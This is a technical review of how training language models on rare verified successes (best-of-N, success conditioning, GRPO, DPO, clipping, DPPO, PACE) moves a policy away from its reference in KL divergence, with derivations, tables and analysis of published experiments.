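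A verifier with two verdicts behaves like this example, however many different responses there are. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it fails only when all N draws fail, so its pass rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. It also keeps the reference policy's proportions within each verdict, so its divergence is the minimum for that pass rate. With p = 1/16 and N = 16, it passes 64% of the time with a divergence of 1.16 nats. The general formula gives 0.68 nats more, which would be correct if best-of-16 also ranked responses with the same verdict on a fine scale.

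| Reference pass rate | Best-of-16 pass rate | Best-of-16, nats | Success conditioning, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 1/16 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 2.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 6.91 |

As successes become rarer, best-of-16's KL divergence from the reference model peaks at about 1.5 nats and then falls towards zero, because 16 draws seldom contain a very rare success. When all 16 fail, best-of-16 still returns an ordinary failure. Success conditioning discards the failures, so its KL divergence keeps rising.

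Much of the training called "best-of-N" is closer to success conditioning in this respect. Rao and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. A group with no accepted response cannot supply a pair, so it drops out of the training set. The remaining preferred responses follow the distribution π₊, and imitating them exactly would produce a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference model, which can be well above the best-of-N figure.

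### Does a larger N violate the trust region?

Rao and colleagues' lower bound is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that a large N takes training outside the trust region even when the verifier is perfect. They argue that this happens because a large N pushes the policy towards responses in the tail of its distribution.

For any one prompt, the number of draws does not affect what an accepted response looks like. Each is an independent draw from the reference policy's accepted responses, so one found on the fiftieth attempt is, on average, no more unusual than one found on the first. Accepted responses to that prompt are rare as a group, and would be just as rare if the engineers had happened to find one in only two draws.

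N does affect which prompts enter the training data. Suppose that half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have a pass rate of 1%, and that training keeps every prompt with at least one accepted and one rejected response. With N = 2, it keeps half of the easy prompts and 2% of the hard ones, and conditioning exactly on success requires an average KL divergence of 0.84 nats on the prompts it keeps. With N = 16, it keeps nearly all the easy prompts and 15% of the hard ones, and the average rises to 1.20 nats. With N = 64, it keeps 47% of the hard prompts and the average is 1.95 nats. Rao and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their appendix, where a larger sampling budget admits problems that a smaller one would have excluded. Training with a small N moves the policy less partly because it excludes many of the hard prompts.

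The bound also applies to every other method that reaches the same pass rate, including PACE, which Rao and colleagues propose. PACE draws two responses. If both fail, it gives the model a failed attempt and the correct answer and prompts it for a corrected solution, which it uses for training if the solution passes further checks. Rao and colleagues argue that drawing so few samples keeps the target within the trust region. But a model trained on corrected solutions until it can pass a 1/16 prompt 90% of the time without seeing the answer must still move at least 2.18 nats on that prompt. It may have to move further, because a model that can see the answer may write different kinds of solutions from those it would have found unaided. Rao and colleagues did measure a smaller divergence with PACE than with large-N training, but their lower bound cannot explain the difference on prompts where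 both reach the same pass rate.

The derivation also does not give a KL limit, so it cannot establish that a shift violates one. Rao and colleagues say that the shift often exceeds what the optimiser can handle and cite earlier experiments as evidence of the resulting instability. If the limit were 0.02 nats per round, training could exceed it even on easy prompts. Raising a pass rate from 50% to 90% requires 0.37 nats, about 18 times the limit, although two samples are often enough to find a success. The same limit would allow a pass rate to rise from 1/16 (6.25%) to 11.6% in one round. Whether a round of training exceeds the limit depends on how much it tries to improve the pass rate on each prompt, which a large N does not determine.

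### A trust region that grows with rarity

Russo reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, proving that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem. The theorem measures distance by the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average, under the old policy, of the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ ρ(y) · [π(y)/ρ(y) − 1]²

The problem is to maximise the surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's pass rate from the old policy's samples, while keeping a weighted sum of the chi-squared divergences between next-token distributions within a radius. The divergence at each partial response is weighted by how often that partial response occurs in successful responses.

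Russo defines the *action-influence* at a partial response as the variance of the chance of success across possible next tokens, divided by the square of the mean chance. The radius is the sum of these values, with the same weights as before, so it is determined by the data. Action-influence is large when the choice of next token strongly affects the chance of success, and zero when every token leaves the same chance. Under success conditioning, it equals both the chi-squared divergence at that partial response and the relative improvement from choosing the next token by the new policy.

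The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It treats a change of policy as a vector whose entries are the relative changes in each token's probability. A second vector gives each token's advantage, relative to the current chance of success. The surrogate's predicted gain is proportional to the inner product of the two, which is largest, for a change of limited length, when the change points in the same direction as the advantages. Success conditioning makes the change equal to the advantage vector, so it is optimal for the radius that corresponds to that vector's length. Half the change would also be optimal, for a quarter of the radius, because the radius scales with the square of the length. The theorem therefore proves that success conditioning moves the policy in the best direction, but not that the move is small.

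For whole responses, it is easy to see how large the move can be. Treat the complete response as a single action. An accepted response has a relative change of 1/p − 1 and a rejected one has a relative change of −1, so

χ²(π₊‖ρ) = p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) = 1/p − 1

The χ² divergence is 1 at a pass rate of 1/2, 15 at 1/16 and 99 at 1/100. For success conditioning, the KL divergence is ln(1 + χ²). Success conditioning always puts the policy exactly on the boundary of Russo's trust region, and that region grows without limit as successes become rarer.

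The two papers can therefore both be right. Rao and colleagues mean a limit set before looking at the data, which learning a rare success can easily exceed. Russo's limit adjusts to whatever change success conditioning makes.

A chi-squared limit fixed in advance would be stricter than a KL limit. With the limit set to 1, a policy could raise a pass rate of 1% to 36% under KL but only to 11% under chi-squared, and a pass rate of 0.01% to 16% under KL but only to 1% under chi-squared. Russo proves more generally that the highest probability a rare action can reach from an initial probability δ shrinks like 1/ln(1/δ) under KL and like √δ under chi-squared. Russo calls success conditioning conservative partly because of this tighter limit on rare actions, but the growing radius cancels the effect when whole responses are the actions and successes are rare.

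Russo also proves that exact success conditioning cannot lower the chance of success from any partial response. This is unsurprising for text with a deterministic verifier, since π₊ always passes. The result matters more when success depends partly on luck, as with unreliable tests or tools. Russo's example is a choice between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, where the old policy picks each equally often. A win is only weak evidence about which machine is better, so success conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to just 50.005%, although always choosing the better machine would give 50.5%. Russo considers hardly changing the policy to be the typical way success conditioning fails.

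The guarantee holds even when the surrogate is badly wrong. For example, if a response consists of two choices, each among four equally likely options, and the verifier accepts only one combination, the pass rate is 1/16. Success conditioning raises the chance of the right option from 1/4 to 1 at both choices. The surrogate predicts a pass rate of 44%, but the actual rate is 100%, because getting the first choice right also increases the benefit of getting the second right. In the earlier example with two sign flips, the surrogate was too optimistic because the two changes undid each other. A large divergence therefore makes the surrogate unreliable, and the error can be in either direction.

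Real training only approximates π₊. Russo shows that for text, a model whose loss on accepted responses is Δ nats per response above the minimum has a pass rate within √(Δ/2) of π₊'s. When π₊ always passes, the data processing inequality gives a sharper bound. If the trained model π̂ has pass rate p̂, its excess loss Δ equals D(π₊‖π̂), which is at least ln(1/p̂), so p̂ is at least e^(−Δ). An excess of 0.5 nats guarantees a pass rate of about 61%, while 2 nats guarantees only about 14%. Before training, the excess is exactly ln(1/p), so the KL divergence needed to learn a rare success is also the amount by which the imitation loss can fall.

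The loss in this result is an average over all the accepted responses the old policy could produce. The guarantee does not apply if a model reaches a low loss on a handful of saved examples by memorising them, which it can do. The guarantee also covers only the prompts in question. Exact success conditioning does not change the policy on other prompts, but a gradient update to a neural network changes weights that all prompts share. Russo leaves the effects of finite data and large-scale optimisation open.

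### Rare successes as a learning signal

Setlur and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can exploit rare, high-scoring responses in a way that imitating a fixed set of solutions cannot. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) builds on their result, which compares a trained policy with the best policy inside a chi-squared trust region of radius κ. The number of samples needed to come close to that best policy is inversely proportional to c, the probability that a sampled response scores at least √κ standard deviations above the average. Reinforcement learning can therefore make use of a model's occasional high-scoring responses even when its average score is poor.

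With a 0/1 reward, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). An accepted response clears the threshold when κ is at most 1/p − 1, which is also Russo's radius for whole responses. In that range, c equals p, so the required number of samples grows like 1/p. This calculation only applies the definition of c. Wachi and colleagues prove their results for a reward that is higher when the model reaches the correct answer sooner, and they list the 0/1 case as an open problem.

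Their own theory also limits how rare a useful success can be. They define a problem's *relative budget* as the maximum response length divided by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct solution. When this ratio is far below 1, the model almost never finishes in time, and the number of samples the theory requires to guarantee improvement grows as the chance of finishing to the power −3/2. If successes become 100 times rarer, the theory requires about 1,000 times as many samples.

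Wachi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO under different length limits. Accuracy was negligible when the relative budget was far below 1, rose sharply as it approached 1, and levelled off beyond about 1.5. These runs support the idea that a model needs a reasonable number of successes to learn from. They do not isolate the effect of divergence, because a longer limit both makes successes more common and gives the model more room to answer.

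As successes become rarer, the number of samples needed to find one grows much faster than the KL divergence needed to learn it. When the pass rate falls from 1/16 to 1/1,000, the divergence from success conditioning rises from 2.77 to 6.91 nats, a factor of 2.5, while the average number of samples per success rises by a factor of 62. For very hard problems, engineers may run out of compute for sampling well before the divergence becomes extreme.

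### Many small rounds

Training is rarely designed to reach its final pass rate in one round. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) describe a method that trains a policy to match its own best-of-N distribution, then repeats the process from the updated policy. They point out that taking the best of N responses, each already the best of N, is the same as taking the best of N² original responses, so after k exact rounds the policy matches best-of-N^k from the fixed starting model. With a 0/1 verifier, this follows because each round raises the failure rate to the power N.

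The table follows a prompt with a starting pass rate of 1/16 through six exact rounds of best-of-2.

| Round | Equivalent to | Pass rate | KL from the previous round, nats | KL from the starting model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-2 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| 2 | best-of-4 | 0.23 | 0.044 | 0.14 |
| 3 | best-of-8 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.48 |
| 4 | best-of-16 | 0.64 | 0.117 | 1.16 |
| 5 | best-of-32 | 0.87 | 0.135 | 2.05 |
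| 6 | best-of-64 | 0.98 | 0.084 | 2.65 |

A limit of 0.15 nats per round would permit all of these updates, even though the final policy is 2.65 nats from the starting model. Four exact rounds of best-of-2 produce the same policy as one exact round of best-of-16, so splitting an update into smaller rounds does not reduce the total shift needed to reach a given pass rate.

Small rounds help for practical reasons. Sessa and colleagues, who worked with learned reward models, chose a small N because a large N takes a lot of compute to sample and makes training more sensitive to errors in estimating how responses rank. Drawing fresh samples after each round also keeps the surrogate's estimates close to the current policy. Like the DeepSeek team, Sessa and colleagues update the policy they measure against during training.

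The lower bound from Rao and colleagues applies to each round in the same way. Their algorithm replaces the reference policy after every round, so p is the pass rate at the start of the round and η is the pass rate at its end. A prompt's pass rate can climb from 1/16 to 90% over ten rounds with about 0.02 nats per round, while making the whole climb in a single round takes at least 2.18 nats.

Training in small rounds still depends on finding successes. At a pass rate of 1/1,000, only about one pair of draws in 500 contains an accepted response, and exact best-of-2 needs ten rounds to raise the pass rate to 64%. Solving such problems sooner requires drawing more samples at the start, when each update can still be small.

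## How training updates turn rare successes into policy drift

The KL divergence is ln(1/p) nats if training produces exactly the success-conditioned policy. A real update uses only a few accepted responses and follows a gradient instead of solving for that policy directly. Depending on the method, the resulting divergence can be well below ln(1/p) or far above it.

### One success in a GRPO group

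Suppose the verifier accepts one response in a group of G. The group's mean reward is 1/G and its standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the accepted response gets an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

When the verifier accepts only one response in a group of G, that response gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Each rejected response gets −1/√(G − 1), which is −0.26 for the group of 16 and −0.13 for the group of 64. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) derives the general formula for an accepted response, √((1 − r̄)/r̄), where r̄ is the share of the group that the verifier accepted.

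A larger advantage does not mean a larger update, because GRPO averages over the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a prompt with k accepted responses contributes exactly

[√(k(G − k)) / G] · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Here s̄₊ is the gradient of a response's log-probability, averaged over the accepted responses, and s̄₋ is the same average over the rejected ones. The multiplier in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only one response is accepted, it is 0.24 at G = 16 and 0.12 at G = 64, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group. Quadrupling the group size therefore cuts the prompt's update by about half, even though it about doubles the accepted response's advantage.

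GRPO's division by the standard deviation still favours hard prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, uses the square of GRPO's multiplier, so a prompt with one success in 64 attempts gets a weight of 0.015, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split prompt. Relative to an evenly split prompt, GRPO therefore gives the lone success about four times as much weight as Dr. GRPO does. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable pass rate, and found that GRPO raised the pass rates of the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation leaves out interference between prompts that share a network's weights.

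A 0/1 verifier limits how much dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can amplify a rare success. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that in groups of eight, this divisor varies by a factor of only 1.51 between a lone success and an even split. Fractional rewards remove that limit. The paper trains models to recommend items with a 0/1 reward, but it also tests an averaged reward, the share of people who named the recommended item. If one response recommends an item that 1 person out of 40 named and the other responses score zero, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 had named its item. In one run with this averaged reward on Llama-3.2-3B, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The scaling may not have been the only cause, because that run also lacked a length control, and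 a different model trained normally with one. A coding verifier that gives partial credit for each test passed could cause the same problem.

### When most groups contain no success

On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight responses would add nothing to the update because every response in the group gets the same verdict. At a pass rate of 5%, the average update from a group of eight is 54% of what a very large group would give, and a group needs 69 samples to reach 95%.

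Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, connect these silent groups to the step size. With learning rate η and N samples per problem, they derive the expected gain in accuracy per sampled response as

(η/N) · a − (η/N)² · b

where a and b do not depend on η or N. The first term is the benefit of following the true gradient. The second is the harm done by random errors in the estimated gradient, which a larger N averages out. If η/N is too large, the second term wins and training lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues then replace N with the average number of samples that fall in groups with both verdicts:

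N̂ = N · [1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ]

At a pass rate of 1%, the effective number of samples N̂ is only 2.4 for 16 samples, so η/N̂ is nearly seven times η/N. With 64 samples, N̂ is 30, and with 256 it is 236. They therefore advise drawing more samples or lowering the learning rate for hard problems.

Replacing N with N̂ is a heuristic, and whether silent groups enlarge the step depends on the implementation. If the loss averages over every group, the silent ones add zeros and the step gets smaller. If the trainer discards them and averages over the rest, each remaining group counts for more. In a batch of 32 prompts with pass rates of 1%, about five groups of 16 contain a success, and averaging over those five gives each one more than six times its normal weight. Adam, the usual optimiser, has a similar effect because it rescales gradients by their recent size. A few lucky responses, some of them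 possibly false positives, can then determine the direction of the whole update.

Large groups make the steps less noisy, but they do not keep the policy close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues took a competition problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had failed in all 4,096 attempts and fine-tuned the model on 50 correct solutions from a stronger one. The pass rate rose to 7 in 512. They then ran GRPO on that one problem with 512 samples per step, and after 50 steps the pass rate was about 80%. By the lower bound for a change in pass rate, the policy had moved at least 2.9 nats from the fine-tuned model on that prompt. They used no KL penalty, and clipping had no effect because they made only one update per batch. The model also had some success on altered versions of the problem before training on them, so it had learned more than the answer.

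### Supervised training on accepted responses

The simplest way to learn from rare successes is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means saving the successful responses and training on them as ordinary text. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) traces this method to work from 2023 and an iterative version, STaR, to 2022. The loss for a saved response y is −ln π(y), so training raises the response's probability.

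Exact success conditioning lowers the loss on every accepted response by ln(1/p), where p is the prompt's pass rate. For example, if the pass rate is 1/16 and the reference policy assigns an accepted 500-token response an average loss of 0.2 nats per token, the loss for the whole response is 100 nats. Success conditioning would reduce it to 97.2 nats, or 0.194 per token.

Nothing in the loss stops training there. If y is the only saved response for the prompt, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model reproduces y word for word every time. That policy has a KL divergence of 100 nats from the reference, compared with 2.77 for success conditioning. Repeated epochs keep moving the model towards it, because the gradient on each token approaches zero only as the token's probability approaches 1.

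The overshoot can show up in the training loss. No policy can lower the average loss over all the accepted responses a model could produce by more than ln(1/p), so a larger average fall on the saved responses has to come from fitting those particular responses. In the example, a fall from 0.2 to 0.15 nats per token is 25 nats per response, about nine times the maximum that success conditioning can produce. This overshoot is the opposite of the over-caution Russo found in exact success conditioning.

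Hard problems make this worse because they yield few correct responses. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) collected solutions to 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four attempts. Ordinary sampling found a correct solution for only 23.75% of them. The researchers trained for a single epoch, which limits memorisation.

More epochs do not always lead to verbatim copying. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on several solutions per problem, written by a stronger model, and measured the share of output tokens that exactly overlapped with a training solution. It stayed below 10% for every model. But a model that had learned to repeat one method in new words would also have a low overlap rate. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems. The single-attempt pass rate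 kept rising, but the chance of solving a problem within several attempts soon began to fall. Other work it cites attributes this pattern to memorised samples and overused templates.

### Why DPO has no natural stopping point

Given an accepted response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ to the same prompt, DPO measures how much the model has come to favour the accepted one, relative to a fixed reference policy ρ:

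Δ = ln[π(y₊)/ρ(y₊)] − ln[π(y₋)/ρ(y₋)]

The loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). β comes from the KL-penalised objective, and engineers commonly treat it as controlling distance from the reference model.

That interpretation relies on the preferences being noisy. If people choose the better response only some of the time, the loss has its minimum at a finite Δ, where the model's preference matches theirs. A verifier with fixed verdicts always prefers the accepted response, so a larger Δ always gives a lower loss. For β = 0.1:

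| Margin Δ, nats | Loss | Gradient, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1% |

At a margin of 10 nats, the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 22,000, yet the gradient is still more than half its original strength. Training ends when the learning rate decays to zero or the steps run out. A prompt that supplies one pair starts with the same gradient factor whether the model succeeded once in two attempts or once in 64, whereas GRPO makes a smaller total update for one success in 64 than for one in two.

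*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contrasts DPO with identity policy optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss, [Δ − 1/(2β)]², where Δ is the margin. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss is smallest at a finite margin. At β = 0.1, that margin is 5 nats, and IPO pulls Δ back if it goes higher.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β controls the divergence poorly. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on human preference data with plain gradient descent. A smaller β should let the policy move further, but it also shrinks the gradient, and at the smallest values the policy hardly moved. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale gradients, hide much of the shrinkage except when β is very small. The divergence peaked at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 and was 0.54 for β = 0.01. Divergence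 could differ several-fold between runs with nearly identical loss curves.

Δ also reveals little about where the probability has gone. It grows whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the accepted one, even if both are falling. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that several groups have observed this. When both fall, the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair, which the verifier may never have checked. In a three-response example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the policy with the lower DPO loss had a lower win rate against the original model and a slightly larger divergence from it.

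### What ratio clipping limits

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between a sampled token's new and previous probabilities, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping is applied to each sampled token separately and does not take into account the other tokens the model could have written at that point.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens. The table supplements their example with the KL divergence in each direction, assuming that all other tokens keep their relative proportions.

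| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Total variation distance | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| D(previous‖new), nats | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| D(new‖previous), nats | 0.036 | 0.43 |

Clipping would stop the change to the rare token well before this point, even though that change barely moves the distribution. It would allow the change to the common token, which moves about 19 times as much probability.

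Clipping also doesn't limit the policy's distance from the reference, because it compares the policy only with the one that generated the current batch. Even if clipping held each increase to exactly 20%, a token with a probability of 1% could pass 50% after 22 batches. At 50%, the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from its starting point is 1.6 nats.

Limiting an estimate of KL instead of the ratio does not necessarily help. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits a common single-sample estimator, r − 1 − ln r, where r is the token's ratio. The paper proves that this is equivalent to clipping the ratio with a wider range above 1 than below it. For example, a limit that permits ratios down to 0.8 also permits ratios up to about 1.23. Wu and colleagues report more stable training and better final performance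 in mathematics, but this limit would still block the change to the rare token in the table and allow the change to the common one.

### Limiting the shift in probability

Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), measures how much probability has moved. Its simplest version compares the sampled token's probability before and after the policy changed. If the difference exceeds a threshold and the update would widen that difference, DPPO drops the token from the update. Another version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, but it performed about the same.

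The first test of DPPO used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve, so stable training should approach a perfect score. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%.

Part of the instability came from the software. Training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that the trust region has to be centred on the probabilities recorded during generation. When they centred it on the values recalculated by the training program, DPPO collapsed too.

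In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, the most damaging updates came from failures. They started from an unstable method with no trust region and blocked only updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a below-average response by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking them stabilised training, but blocking only reductions of 0.8 or more did not. This shows that updates on below-average responses can make a run collapse. It does not show that learning from rare successes is harmless, because the experiment assumed that updates on accepted responses were usually safe.

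The harmful updates might come from mistakes on problems the model nearly always solves, since GRPO penalizes these mistakes most strongly. In a group of 16 responses, a lone failure gets an advantage of −3.9, while each failure alongside a lone success gets only −0.26. Qi and colleagues do not report which problems the updates came from.

Another experiment tested whether clipping holds back rare tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing both the upper and lower limits for tokens with a probability below 10% made training noticeably more efficient, and worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit, which stops the probability of a rare successful token from rising quickly, brought little gain. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs became less varied. In larger runs on mathematics problems, with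 five model configurations of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and stayed stable where the competing methods often did not.

A limit on probability shifts is looser on rare tokens than a KL limit would be. With a threshold of 0.15, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 16% in one batch, which is a divergence of 0.31 nats from the previous policy. A shift of the same size from 50% to 65% is a divergence of only 0.05 nats. DPPO can therefore learn a rare success in fewer batches than clipping allows, with a larger divergence in each.

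Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, a team that includes several of DPPO's authors, criticise its abrupt cutoff. A token just inside the boundary has its full effect and one just outside has none, so nothing pulls back a token that has gone too far. Their alternative, DRPO, multiplies each token's contribution by

1 − (shift in probability)/δ

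when the update would move the token further from the previous policy. The contribution falls to half at half the threshold δ and to zero at the threshold. Beyond it, the sign reverses and the update pulls the token back.

Across six settings, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods. Applying the correction only outside DPPO's boundary worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from pulling back tokens that have crossed it. The paper gives DRPO's threshold as 12.5. If that were δ in this formula, the boundary would never take effect, because a probability can't shift by more than 1. The number may be a coefficient on another scale.

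Training without a trust region did well in some of the six settings, but performance dropped in three. On Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. Ordinary KL penalties also did worse than DRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute this to gradients that depend on probability ratios, a weakness that clipping shares.

### Letting the outcome set the limit

Some methods allow larger steps when the evidence seems better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, argue that a fixed clipping range wastes the strong signal from a rare success. They widen the range according to the response's advantage A and the group's pass rate p_g:

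ε = 0.2 + 0.1 · tanh(A) + 0.1 · 4p_g(1 − p_g)

The formula does not give rare successes the widest range, even though they motivated it. A lone success in a group of eight gets a range of 0.34 instead of 0.2, and a lone success in a group of 64 gets only 0.31. An accepted response in an evenly split group gets 0.38, because the last term is largest at a pass rate of one half.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, ETR averaged 51.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for a fixed range of 0.2 and 48.7% for 0.28. In groups of eight, ETR's range for accepted responses never falls below 0.28, so some of its advantage may come simply from having a wider range. A fixed range of about 0.35 would have been a fairer comparison.

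de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, control the selection of responses instead. Their method keeps recent responses in a buffer, repeatedly draws C of them at random, and trains on the best K of each draw, with a KL penalty. From their formula for the selection probabilities, it follows that even the best response in the buffer can be at most C/K times as likely to be chosen as an average one. With C = 6 and K = 3, the selected responses are at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the buffer's own distribution. Training only on a lone success among 1,000 responses would mean a shift of 6.91 nats.

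The drawback of that limit is that a draw with no successes still selects failures. The limit also applies only to the data chosen in one round. A rare success can be selected again for as long as it stays in the buffer, so the policy can still drift towards it. On Sokoban puzzles and a question-answering task with web search, de Vries and colleagues matched the performance of GRPO and PPO without sampling groups of responses to the same prompt.

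## Experiments that vary the number of samples per problem

Rao and colleagues tested whether drawing more samples per problem causes more drift by training models with iterative DPO on 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per question. They compared these runs with PACE, which draws two responses and corrects failures. KL divergence rose with the number of responses, but so did the amount of training, and accuracy fell for only one of the three main models.

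### The training runs and PACE

The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3's long reasoning mode turned off. In each of four rounds, each model answered 40,000 randomly chosen questions, and an answer-matching verifier checked the responses. Every question with at least one accepted and one rejected response supplied a preference pair. DPO trained the model on these pairs for two epochs with β = 0.1, and the updated model became the reference for the next round.

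PACE uses the same loss and the same number of rounds but builds its pairs differently:

1. The model writes two responses to a question. If both are correct, PACE discards the question. If only one is correct, the two responses form an ordinary preference pair.
2. If both are wrong, the model receives the question, one of its failed attempts and the correct final answer, and writes a new solution that leads to that answer.
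3. PACE removes the final answer from the new solution and lets the model continue from the remaining reasoning, always choosing the most probable next token. It keeps the solution only if the model reaches the correct answer again.
4. The corrected solution becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is whichever of the two failures has the higher probability under the current model.

A question therefore needs at most three full responses, plus the check in step 3. Because each correction starts from a failed attempt, the two responses in a pair are usually very similar. Rao and colleagues argue that this similarity makes DPO target the error instead of superficial differences between unrelated attempts. The check removes solutions that state the answer without deriving it, but a flawed derivation can still pass. One of the paper's example corrections contains minor logical errors.

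### Accuracy at different values of N

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The standard deviation over three random seeds was at most 0.8 points.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| N = 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| N = 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| N = 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| N = 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
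| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

Increasing the number of samples per problem (N) from 2 to 16 lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on Llama, raised it by 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B and made little difference on Qwen3-8B. PACE scored highest on two of the three models, although its lead over N = 2 on Llama was only 0.5 points. It was about five times as fast as N = 16 on Llama and Qwen3-4B, but so was ordinary DPO with N = 2.

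Rao and colleagues also ran a single round on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, using 7,500 problems. With long reasoning turned off, as in the main runs, DPO's accuracy rose with every increase in N, from 33.7% at N = 2 to 36.3% at N = 16, while PACE reached 34.1%. With long reasoning on, DPO peaked at 40.6% at N = 8, the same as PACE, and scored 39.9% at N = 16. GRPO also did best at N = 8. N = 16 beat N = 2 in all six of these comparisons except Llama.

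Further tests on Llama measured which parts of PACE matter. Without the check in step 3, accuracy was 21.0%, below the 21.7% from plain DPO with two samples. Hiding the failed attempt from the model while it wrote the correction gave 18.0%. Training on the corrected solutions by ordinary imitation, with no rejected responses, gave 11.0%, well below the 17.9% that the model scored before any training. Any benefit from PACE therefore depends on filtering the corrections and contrasting them with failures.

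### What the KL measurements show

For the Llama runs, Rao and colleagues measured the divergence from the reference policy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The last column below gives their figures divided by the average number of training pairs.

| Run | KL divergence | Training pairs | KL per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 0.0031 | 5,246 | 0.0059 |
| N = 4 | 0.0045 | 9,692 | 0.0046 |
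| N = 8 | 0.0058 | 13,224 | 0.0044 |
| N = 16 | 0.0071 | 16,241 | 0.0044 |
| PACE | 0.0029 | 6,197 | 0.0047 |

The divergence grows by about 0.0013 each time N doubles, which fits the logarithmic growth in the paper's lower bound. It also fits the growth in the number of pairs about as well. The N = 16 run had three times as many pairs as the N = 2 run, so with 128 pairs per update and two epochs, it made about 254 updates per round instead of 82. A model that trains for longer usually moves further, whatever the data. Per pair, N = 2 moved the model most, and PACE moved it about as much as the larger values of N did.

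A test that fixed the number of pairs at 5,000 separates the two explanations better. Accuracy was 21.3% for N = 2 and N = 4, 21.4% for N = 8 and N = 16, and 21.9% for PACE. These figures show no decline at N = 16, although Rao and colleagues write that it regresses in this test. The N = 16 run scored higher with 5,000 pairs than with about 16,000, so the drop in the main Llama run may come from too much training on each round's data rather than from the rarity of the successes. They did not report KL divergence for this test, so it is unknown whether a larger N still moves the model further when the amount of training is equal.

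They also do not give the unit of the KL figures. If it is nats per response, all five runs barely moved from the reference model. If it is nats per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of about 1.6 nats at N = 2 and 3.6 nats at N = 16. A limit of 0.02 nats per response would allow all five runs if the figures are per response and none if they are per token. Neither unit supports the idea that N = 2 stays within the trust region while N = 16 leaves it.

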